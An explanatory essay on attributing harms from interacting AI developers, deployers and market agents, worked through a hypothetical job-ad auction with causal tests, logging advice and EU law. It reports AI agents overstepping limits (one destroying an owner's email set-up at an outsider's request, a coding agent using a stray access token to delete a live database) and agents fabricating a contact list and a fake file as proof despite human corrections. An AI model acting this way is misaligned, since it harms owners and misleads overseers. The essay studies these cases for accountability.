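# Attributing harmful AI outcomes that emerge from developer, deployer, and market interactions

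## The parties to a shared harm and the questions to ask about it

Attributing an AI harm means tracing it to the parties and conditions that produced it, then deciding who should answer for it and how. This is fairly simple when one company builds and runs the system that injures someone. It is harder when one firm trained the model, a second configured it, a client gave it a goal, and other firms' software in the market determined the result. Such a chain can cause harm that nobody in it intended and that often nobody in it can see happening. Online advertising provides many of the clearest cases, because an auction determines who sees each ad and every bidder affects the result for the others.

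### Who controls what, and who can see it

The developer builds or trains the AI model and controls its training data, its training goal and any limits built into it before release. A company that trains a language model may know that the model muddles dates, but it will not know that a dental clinic has just connected the model to its appointment book. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers usually know a model's failures well but know little about its eventual use.

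The clinic is the deployer, the party that configures the model and puts it to a particular use. It writes the instructions and grants the permissions, so it decides whether the assistant may cancel an appointment or only suggest a new time. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, as Reed and colleagues point out, yet they customize the model in the settings where people get hurt. The user is whoever the system works for on a given occasion, here a patient who asks it to move her Tuesday check-up. She knows best how a mistake would affect her, but she is the least likely to learn about defects introduced earlier in the chain.

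A market adds two more parties, the market operator and competing agents. The operator sets and runs the rules under which agents bid, trade or compete. For example, an online marketplace that ranks sellers' kettles controls the ranking formula and the terms of entry. It sees every seller's price, but rarely the reasoning behind it. Competing agents are the programs that act for everyone else in the market. If two kettle sellers each use software that resets prices every hour, each program controls one price and can read the other's. Each program therefore affects what the other does next, though neither seller knows what instructions the rival gave.

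These labels do not match the legal ones exactly. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is roughly the developer, and the "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out how the Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of finished systems, and deployers. That division has no separate category for the operator of a market where those systems interact. One company can also hold several roles. An ad platform that ranks ads with a model it trained itself is developer, deployer and market operator at once. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a useful rule for finding the supplier behind a failure, which is to identify the component through which the harm acted before asking who supplied it. This order keeps an investigator from starting with the best-known company.

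The evidence is also scattered, because the parties see different things. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call one part of this problem the "observability gap." The company hosting a model logs every call to it under a customer's account but does not see what the agent then does in the world. The person affected sees the agent's actions but does not know whose account is behind them. In 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. No one established that the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations came together. Most people harmed by an AI system cannot count on having the skilled staff and good logs that both organizations had.

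### Cause, fault and payment

Suppose a courier, texting while driving a company van, hits a parked car. We can ask what caused the damage, who was at fault, and who must pay. The texting caused the damage, but so did the dispatcher's choice of street and the car owner's decision to park there, since the van would have missed the car if either had chosen differently. The courier was at fault for failing to drive as a driver ought to. The employer very often must pay, even if it trained and supervised its drivers well, because many legal systems hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. So the car's owner contributed to the damage but was not at fault and does not have to pay, while the employer may owe the full amount without having done anything wrong.

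The same separation is needed for AI, and people often skip it. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) build on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish several senses of "responsible." On their account, a party is causally responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, even if not the main one. To be blameworthy, it must also have been able to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of the care that others could expect. They treat the duties attached to a party's role separately, which helps in judging fault because we need to know what a deployer's job was before we can say it failed to do it.

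Confusing causation with blame or liability leads to errors in both directions. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. Porter and colleagues think it better to keep looking for causes, while remembering that causing a harm is never enough, by itself, for blame or liability. The opposite error is to blame the person closest to the harm and look no further. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. She had been negligent and pleaded guilty, but investigators had also documented engineering failures, and prosecutors did not charge the Uber division that ran the tests.

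An AI system can be an answer only to the question of what caused the harm. No legal system treats one as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to refrain from acting as it does. "The algorithm did it" may therefore be a true statement about causes, but it does not settle who is at fault or who should pay.

Several parties may be at fault for a single harm, even in a laboratory with one agent and no market. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. One agent wrecked its owner's email set-up at an outsider's request. Fault could lie with the outsider who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who had not restricted access, the software makers who had allowed the agent to run any command,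 and the provider that had trained a model that could be talked into this.

It is hard to settle who should pay for a harm because suppliers and users of AI agents each resist bearing the risk, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Suppliers cannot anticipate what customers will do with an agent, so they cannot estimate their liability. Users are badly placed to spot a defect and may be unable to fix one they find. Contracts can divide the risk between the two, but only after legislators and courts have made clear what each owes.

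### Many hands, and the responsibility gap

In political philosophy, Thompson (1980) named this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. By the 1990s, philosophers of computing had applied the idea to software, since large programs also pass through many teams and firms.

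Thompson argued again in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that two obvious remedies both fail. Holding only the organization responsible treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did, while holding individuals responsible tends to blame people who could not have prevented the outcome. Thompson is most critical of the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it clears one person, it also clears the next, until nobody is responsible, so he thinks it should clear no one. Yet he concedes that even careful blaming leaves some of the harm unaccounted for, because everyone's combined fault in an oil spill or a bank collapse still looks small beside the damage. He proposes naming people in advance whose job is to monitor the organization's structure and get it changed, so that someone can be held to account next time.

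AI supply chains can make attribution harder because the firm using a system may not know about a risk in it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for this. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, a supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' parts interact. In the third case, the risk does not show until the system is in use, so no one could have reported it earlier. Interacting agents add more possible contributors to a harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what may shape a single agent's behavior: standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, the tools it calls, and other agents.

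*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises a different worry. It starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so takes on both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. This division fails for machines that keep learning after delivery. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings. Nor was it a malfunction in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such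 machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The main reply is that people made choices at every stage. Somebody decided to run the training, somebody granted the permissions, and somebody switched the system on among people who might get hurt. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap would require people to decide first to release machines that no one can understand or control, and then to accept that no one answers for them. The technology doesn't force the second decision. Strict liability, under which a party pays for certain harms however careful it was, already holds people to account for outcomes beyond their control. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

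Johnson's reply seems right but incomplete. It returns attention to people's choices, but it does not identify who chose badly, and in a market each choice may look reasonable on its own. The problem of many hands therefore remains. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the responsibility gap was never a separate problem, because it reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. Of the two, many hands better describes harms that come out of auctions, at least. The bidding software may work exactly as configured, and the harm comes from how its settings combine with those of other bidders.

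### How an ad auction works

When someone opens a page or an app with room for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Each advertiser, or software acting for it, submits a bid, such as the most it will pay for a click. A model predicts how likely the person is to respond to each ad. The platform combines the bid and the prediction into a score, typically by multiplying them, and sometimes adjusts for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest score gets the space. The platform's rules set the price the winner pays, which in many auctions is just enough to beat the runner-up.

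An advertiser can therefore win one person's attention and lose the next person's with the same bid, because the prediction or the competition may differ between the two people.

### The warehouse job

In a hypothetical case, an employer has a warehouse job to fill and wants men and women to see the advertisement equally. It hires an advertising agency, which uses an AI bidding agent and sets it to seek clicks at a fixed bid. The agent relies on a developer's model to predict who will click, and the model predicts fewer clicks from women. Other advertisers of unrelated products lawfully bid more to reach women than to reach men. The platform runs its auctions by the usual rules and shows the job ad mostly to men. Some women who would have applied never learn about the job.

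In the terms above, the employer is the user, the agency is the deployer, the platform is the market operator, and the rivals' software supplies the competing agents. Whenever the viewer was a woman, the lower prediction reduced the ad's score, and the rivals' higher bids raised the score it had to beat. Whether either effect alone would have been enough to make the ad lose depends on the amounts.

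Each party has a defense. The employer asked for equal treatment, the agency chose an ordinary setting, and the developer built a model to predict clicks, which it does as intended. The rivals wanted customers and had never heard of the warehouse. The platform applied the same formula to all of them. None of them saw the whole process, either. The agency knew its own bid but not the rivals', and the developer may not have known that anyone was using its model to advertise jobs.

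Sorting out such a case takes seven steps, in this order:

1. Define the outcome precisely and choose a test of causation, because "the ad reached too few women" can mean several things, each with different causes.
2. Secure the records before their holders delete them.
3. Test which step or setting made the difference.
4. Measure what the auction and the competing agents added.
5. Divide the outcome among its contributors, as far as it can be divided.
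6. Judge which contributors were at fault, given what each knew and controlled.
7. Apply the law on who must pay, including where the shares cannot be separated or nobody was at fault.

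## Defining the outcome and choosing a test of causation

Women received 20% of the views of the warehouse ad. To decide how bad that is, an investigator needs a baseline to compare it with. The employer wanted men and women to see the ad equally, so the obvious baseline is 50%, which makes the shortfall 30 percentage points. Other baselines are defensible, such as women's share of the people the ad could have reached. If that share were 40%, the shortfall would be 20 points. For simplicity, this example assumes that the audience was evenly split.

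*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) subtracts any unavoidable part of the probability of a bad outcome before attributing responsibility. In its example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and a crash is certain. Had both tried to brake, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, so both would still have failed and crashed with probability 0.12. Only the remaining 0.88 can be attributed.

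Each candidate cause needs its own baseline too, because "without the developer's model" could mean a different model or no model at all. The warehouse case has three candidates:

- M is the developer's skewed model. Without M, the agent uses a model that predicts the same click rate for men and women.
- C is the agency's settings, which make the agent seek clicks at a fixed bid. Without C, the agent buys views at one price for everyone and ignores click predictions.
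- R is the rivals' higher bids for women. Without R, the rivals still compete but bid the same for women as for men.

The platform's scoring formula is not on the list because it stays the same throughout. Its absence does not clear the platform, since nobody has yet asked what a different formula would have done. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the example of a crash that a traffic engineer may attribute to the road design, a sociologist to the pub beside the highway, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. All of these answers can be reasonable, and which one an investigator reaches depends partly on which candidates she started with.

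### Writing the case down as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that the investigator wants to explain. Facts from outside the model determine the values of the other variables. The equations run only from cause to effect. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but moving the needle by hand does not change the air pressure. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the investigator intervenes on the model by setting one variable to a chosen value, discarding its equation, and leaving the other equations unchanged.

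Here M, C and R each equal 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. S is the shortfall in percentage points. These are the invented figures for all eight combinations:

| Factors present | Women's share of views | Shortfall (S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| M | 50% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 |
| R | 40% | 10 |
| M and C | 38% | 12 |
| M and R | 40% | 10 |
| C and R | 34% | 16 |
| M, C and R | 20% | 30 |

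The same figures fit into one equation:

S = 10R + 12MC + 6CR + 2MCR

A product such as MC equals 1 only when both factors are present. Neither M nor C has a term of its own, so neither causes harm alone. A skewed prediction is harmless if the agent ignores predictions, and seeking clicks is harmless if the predictions and the rivals' bids are even.

Only the bottom row describes what happened. The other seven describe what would have happened, and obtaining such figures for a real auction takes experiments or replays. Halpern and Hitchcock regard such claims as objective. Once the investigator has picked the variables, the facts determine which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check them. The choice of variables is partly subjective, though they offer some rules to constrain it.

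A variable needs enough values to separate cases that have different effects. If a stuck door opens only to a hard shove, but any push sets off the burglar alarm, the model needs separate values for no push, a normal push and a hard push. R would likewise need more than two values if small and large differences in the rivals' bids had different effects. Two variables also must not overlap in meaning. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot both be variables, because nobody can make the first false while keeping the second true.

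Causes also must not run in a circle, which is a difficulty in markets where bidding agents react to one another. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a camper who will stay at home if the forest burns in May, but will start a fire himself if he goes in June. A single variable for "forest fire" would be both a cause and an effect of his trip, so they use a separate variable for each month. An investigator can likewise treat a rival's bid at ten o'clock and its bid at eleven as separate variables.

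### The but-for test, applied twice

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose the complaint is that the ad had a shortfall of at least 20 points. The shortfall would have been 16 without M, 10 without C, and 12 without R. All three are below 20, so each factor is a but-for cause. Clausen Miller's *Change of Course*, a law firm's commentary on a case discussed below, notes that a single injury can have many but-for causes.

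Now suppose the facts are the same, but the complaint is of a shortfall of at least 10 points. Removing the factors one at a time leaves shortfalls of 16, 10 and 12 points, as before, but each now counts as a harm. No factor is therefore a but-for cause, and each party can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it.

This is overdetermination. Because of it, a regulator that tries to protect women better by lowering the permitted shortfall from 20 points to 10 makes it harder to show that anyone caused a breach.

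The investigator could avoid thresholds by asking how much each factor added to the shortfall. Removing M reduces the shortfall by 14 points, removing C by 20, and removing R by 18. These reductions add up to 52 points, but the whole shortfall was only 30, so they cannot serve as shares without a further method of division. Many legal and regulatory questions also have a threshold built in, such as whether the ad broke the rule.

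### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for cases where the but-for test fails. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simpler version. Under this version, a set of factors caused an outcome if the factors and the outcome both occurred, changing those factors would have prevented the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have. When checking whether a change would have prevented the outcome, the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values.

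In symbols, let K be the causal model, u the outside facts, X the candidate factors, x their actual values, and φ the outcome. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

1. (K, u) ⊨ X = x and (K, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ for X, such that (K, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
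3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition matters most, and it is the one Halpern changed. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) lists three main versions of the definition, which differ mostly in this condition. The two older versions let the investigator set W to values it never had, while the modified version allows only actual values. If W is empty and X is a single factor, the second condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

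In the earlier example of a shortfall of at least 10 points, no single factor passes the second condition. Freezing the others does not help, because the model has no variables between the factors and the shortfall. So the investigator tries pairs. The shortfall is 0 if M and R are absent, or if C and R are absent. If M and C are absent, R still produces a shortfall of 10. Removing all three factors would also prevent the harm, but that set is larger than necessary.

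The actual causes are therefore the pairs {M, R} and {C, R}. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause." R belongs to both pairs, so the shortfall could have stayed below 10 only if the rivals had bid differently, though that alone would not have been enough.

### How the law handles too many causes

Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Under the but-for test, neither fire counts as a cause. One legal answer was the substantial-factor test, under which jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. According to Clausen Miller, courts came to use this wording in negligence cases generally, not just in the exceptional ones that needed it.

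In *Doull v. Foster*, a suit over a nurse practitioner's treatment of a patient, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) dropped the substantial-factor test in most cases, calling it "unnecessarily confusing." It made but-for causation the standard in those cases, including ones with several alleged causes, following the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The court made an exception for the two-fires case, where the judge tells jurors that they may find causation without using the but-for test (Massachusetts Bar Association, 2021). It also kept the substantial-factor test, for the time being, in asbestos and toxic-exposure cases. *Premises Liability* (2024), one of the state's model jury instructions, has separate wording for a single cause, for multiple causes, and for "the rare case" of multiple simultaneous sufficient causes.

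It is sensible to excuse jurors from a test that fails, but they still need another question to answer. The legal scholar Richard Wright offered one in the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set." In Wright's wording, as set out in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), a condition was a cause if it was necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. "Sufficient" has to mean enough to produce the outcome, not merely enough to infer it. A falling barometer may let us infer that a storm is coming, but it does not produce one.

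In the warehouse case, two minimal sets of factors are sufficient for a shortfall of at least 10 points: R alone, and M and C together. Each factor is necessary to one of these sets, so all three are NESS causes. Halpern's pairs follow from the same facts, because preventing the harm would have required breaking both sets by removing R and either M or C.

Halpern's pairs identify what would have had to change to prevent the harm. NESS gives a separate answer for each party, which suits a court that has to consider defendants one at a time. NESS also covers a gap that the Massachusetts exception may leave. The rivals' bids were a sufficient cause in the two-fires sense, but the skewed model was not, because it also needed the agency's settings. The developer could therefore argue that it falls outside the exception and is entitled to the ordinary but-for test, which would clear it, although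 that argument fails under NESS.

Wright rejects counterfactual definitions of causation and distrusts attempts to express causation in structural equations. Beckers replies that someone who rejects counterfactual definitions can still use structural equations, since they can express the NESS test. He then adds a counterfactual condition to the NESS test, so that a cause must also make a difference in some alternative scenario.

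The three tests give these results for every possible threshold:

| Harm begins at a shortfall of | But-for causes | Actual causes (modified definition) | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | None | {M, R} and {C, R} | M, C, R |
| Above 10, up to 12 | C | {C} and {M, R} | M, C, R |
| Above 12, up to 16 | C, R | {C} and {R} | C, R |
| Above 16, up to 30 | M, C, R | {M}, {C} and {R} | M, C, R |

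The third row shows a risk in choosing a threshold. If harm begins at 15 points, the developer's model is not a cause on any of the tests, although it made the actual shortfall 14 points worse. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it takes 50, the two are a cause only together. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause under the modified definition. Halpern concedes that the law would typically count the second company as a contributor too, and says the right answer is not clear.

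An investigator should therefore choose the threshold before working out the table, and for a reason unrelated to who the parties are. The investigator should also report whether a nearby threshold would change the result.

### When one cause gets in first

In the two-fires case both causes operate, whereas in preemption one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause, yet hardly anyone doubts that she broke the bottle.

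The same thing can happen in an ad auction. Suppose a woman opens a page, and a shoe ad scores 3, a bank's ad scores 2.5, and the job ad scores 2. She sees the shoe ad. If the shoe seller had not bid, the bank would have won, and she still would not have seen the job ad.

The shoe seller's bid counts as an actual cause only because the test lets the investigator hold a variable fixed. Suppose the model includes a variable for whether the bank's ad appeared. It did not, so she holds that fact fixed and removes the shoe seller's bid. The job ad then gets the space. Removing the bank's bid changes nothing, whatever else she holds fixed, because the shoe ad still wins.

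The result depends on that extra variable. The bank and the shoe seller would look like joint causes if the model contained only the bids. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from such cases that, to show which of two candidates was the cause, a model must include a variable that would have been different if the other had been the cause, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body. In an auction, that variable is the record of which ad won.

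### Does the answer depend on who builds the model?

The main objection to these methods is that an investigator can get a different verdict by choosing different variables. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) uses an earlier version of the definition to construct an infinite series of models. Each model adds a variable and preserves every relationship among the existing ones, yet the answer to "did A cause B?" keeps switching between yes and no.

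The philosopher Ned Hall objected to an example in which rewriting the variables turns an unrelated event into a cause. He called the result "plainly silly," even if it holds only relative to a model. Halpern answers that the two models describe different stories. Suppose pollsters record Betty and Edward as Democrats. If Alice asked Betty and David asked Edward, David's report had nothing to do with Betty's entry. But if nobody asked Betty, and a third pollster learned only that she and Edward agree, David's report about Edward is part of the reason for Betty's entry. The entries are identical in both stories, so choosing between the models requires finding out who asked whom.

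This is a good reply when the disagreement is about facts, but it does not address the endless switching. For that, Halpern relies on a notion of normality. The switching happens only if the added variables take abnormal values. If investigators consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, and the added variables normally behave as they did, a single factor that was not a cause can never become one as the model grows. Halpern admits that this is a strong assumption but thinks it is often reasonable, because variables left out of a model usually behave as expected.

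*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) introduced normality because equations alone cannot separate some cases that people judge differently. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The equation for survival has the same form as the one for a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire, but few would say that the antidote saved the drinker. People seem to judge the two cases differently because poisoned coffee is abnormal.

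But someone has to decide what is normal, and Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking of how normal the alternatives are. They reply that an opponent can challenge the ranking because norms have recognizable sources, including what usually happens, what people think right, and what the law or an institution's rules require. For example, a seat belt that breaks can count as a cause of a death if it fell below the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash.

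In the warehouse case, this freedom could determine the result of the causal test. Bidding more to reach women is lawful and, we assume, common among advertisers. A defense expert might argue that any alternative without R is less normal than what happened and should therefore be excluded. Every remaining case has a shortfall of at least 10 points, so a harm defined at that level would have no cause. The lawfulness of the rivals' bids would then have decided a question about their effects. It is safer to run the causal tests without any ranking and consider norms when judging fault, because a contributor need not have done anything wrong.

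Causation is also harder to test when agents react to one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss an assassin who poisons the coffee only after seeing the bodyguard add the antidote. If the poisoning is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so the modified definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee. A bidding agent that raises its bid only in response to another's bid can lead to the same mistake. Ranking alternatives by normality resolves the coffee case, but Triantafyllou and colleagues construct others where it fails. They propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. In simulated card games, correcting for this and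 a related flaw changed the agents' measured responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the attribution method.

They also warn that when agents act partly at random, several models can fit the observed behavior equally well but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. So for a real auction, an investigator may be able to give only a range for some rows of the table. If a range crosses the threshold for harm, the causal verdict is uncertain.

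## Securing the records that link an outcome to its contributors

The warehouse figures are fictional. To get real ones, an investigator would have to learn how the model scored women, what the agency had told its agent to do, and what the rivals bid. Several companies hold that information, and any of them may delete or overwrite its part before anyone complains. The investigator should ask for all of these records at the outset:

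| Record | Who holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer, or the company hosting the model | The host updates the model but keeps its name |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and settings | The agency | Someone edits them and keeps no earlier copy |
| Permissions | The agency, and each service the agent can log in to | Staff tighten them after an incident and overwrite the old ones |
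| User's instructions | The employer and the agency | They were in a phone call or a deleted chat |
| Messages between agents | Each agent's operator, often only its own side | An operator keeps a summary and discards the text |
| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other software) | The agency, and the services that received them | The log was on a machine that the agent damaged |
| Bids, prices and rivals' activity | The platform has all of them, each bidder only its own | The platform keeps winning bids and discards losing ones |

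The losing bids matter because the warehouse ad lost so many of its auctions for women. Without those bids, nobody can work out how close the ad came to winning, or what would have happened if its rivals had bid the same for women as for men.

Instructions and permissions also need dates. Shapira and colleagues let their agents edit their own operating instructions. An outsider planted a link in one agent's memory. The link led to a "constitution" that people outside the system could keep editing, and the agent passed the link to a second agent without prompting. To explain what either agent did on a given day, an investigator would need the text as it stood that day.

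*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a company that authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. From the company's current settings, the agent would appear to have ignored its limit, but it never read the new one.

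### What to log at each handoff

A handoff occurs when one agent passes work or information to another. Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed, readable format for handoffs that gives the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. They also recommend logging each agent's actions and intermediate outputs. A useful log entry for one bid on the warehouse ad would include the time, the agent and its owner, the versions of the model and settings, the predicted click rate, the bid, and the score it had to beat. An investigator could then see whether the ad lost that auction because of a low prediction, a high rival bid, or both.

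Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file whose name suggested that the list existed, and the other agents treated the file as proof. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Logs should therefore record who created each shared file and from what source, because messages alone would not show the file's role.

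### Why a complete log may still not name anyone

Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organization that authorized the agent's action. A log can show which agent acted without showing who authorized the action.

Suppose the agency runs campaigns for ten employers through one account on the ad platform. The platform records every bid under the agency's name only, so nobody can tell from the log which employer's campaign placed it. The same problem arises when one agent serves several clients and nobody records the client for each task. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, tied to a named owner. Two copies of one model need different identifiers because they may have different instructions.

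An identifier is of little use unless others can verify it. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account whether it was still genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes.

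When agents from different companies interact, each company has its own log, and nobody can join the logs without shared identifiers. Reid and colleagues propose a common identity system and a log that reveals tampering. Each company would cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions, which commits the company to one version of events but does not prove that the actions happened.

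Even perfect records will not always identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Shapira and colleagues found that when agents set off one another's behavior, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers. They describe this responsibility as "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs." Their evidence comes from case studies in which people tried to make agents fail, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues ask builders and deployers, at a minimum, to state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

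### Standards and legal duties

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its activity, has conventions for recording the model, agent and tool involved in each operation. In 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, and they left out the text of prompts and replies unless the operator opted in. Two companies could therefore both follow the conventions and produce compatible logs that lack the messages an investigator most needs.

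In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Shapira and colleagues say its priorities include agent identity, authorization and security. They leave open whether current agents can support such standards, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably verify who gave an instruction.

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and requires their providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act's high-risk list includes recruitment systems that place targeted job advertisements, so it may well cover the warehouse agent. These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028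 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even when they apply, they probably won't cover a rival's agent that bids on shoe ads, although its bids helped to keep the job ad from women.

### Turning records into shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate responsibility from such records. They start with a list of the parties and the components that each developed, deployed or maintained. They then define a party's causal contribution as

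κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here p is the party, ω is the harm, τ is the sequence of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with the party's decisions removed or neutralized. So κ is how much the party raised the probability of the harm.

A party's share of responsibility, ρ(p, ω), is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Foreseeability depends on what an informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. The parties' shares and a remainder, ρ_inst, must add up to 1. The remainder falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, but did not.

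In the warehouse case, the formula has the same weakness as the but-for test. With a threshold of 20 points, κ is 1 for the developer, the agency and the rivals. With a threshold of 10 points, every κ is 0 and all responsibility passes to institutions.

The formula also doesn't determine the size of the remainder. Suppose harm begins at 20 points, and the developer and the agency could have foreseen it but the rivals could not. The rules then require the developer and the agency to have equal shares, but they allow either 0.5 each with nothing left over or 0.3 each with 0.4 left for institutions.

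Hu and colleagues then divide responsibility by type, in what they call a responsibility tensor. It is a three-way table, with an entry R[p, ω, d] for each party, harm and dimension of responsibility. They discuss eight dimensions: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. A party's overall share is the weighted sum of its entries:

ρ(p, ω) = Σₖ wₖ R[p, ω, dₖ]

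The weights wₖ add up to 1. Suppose an assessor uses only two dimensions, standards and practice, and scores the developer 0.6 and 0.1 on them and the agency 0.2 and 0.7. If standards have a weight of 0.7 and practice 0.3, the developer's share is 0.45 and the agency's is 0.35. If the assessor swaps the weights, the shares become 0.25 and 0.55, so the agency bears more than the developer even though no fact about the case has changed. Both sets of shares also break the proportionality rule, which requires equal shares here. Hu and colleagues do not explain how to fill in the table so that both rules hold.

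They acknowledge that the weights are value choices and argue that writing them down lets people contest them openly. The entries also involve judgment, because someone has to decide what each party's obligations were. Settling these matters before deployment, as Hu and colleagues recommend, makes sense because no party yet knows which choice will favor it.

They also tested software that looks for signs of trouble while an agent is working. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the software assigned a 51% risk of failure to runs with a misdirected search query, typically about a quarter of the way through the run. Hu and colleagues trace such queries to the developer of the agent's search skill, who didn't limit what it retrieves. But the software shows only that these queries tend to precede failure, not that they cause it. Rerunning the task with a different query would be a better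 test of cause.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database. The founder of PocketOS described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token, a digital key to Railway's systems, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data in nine seconds.

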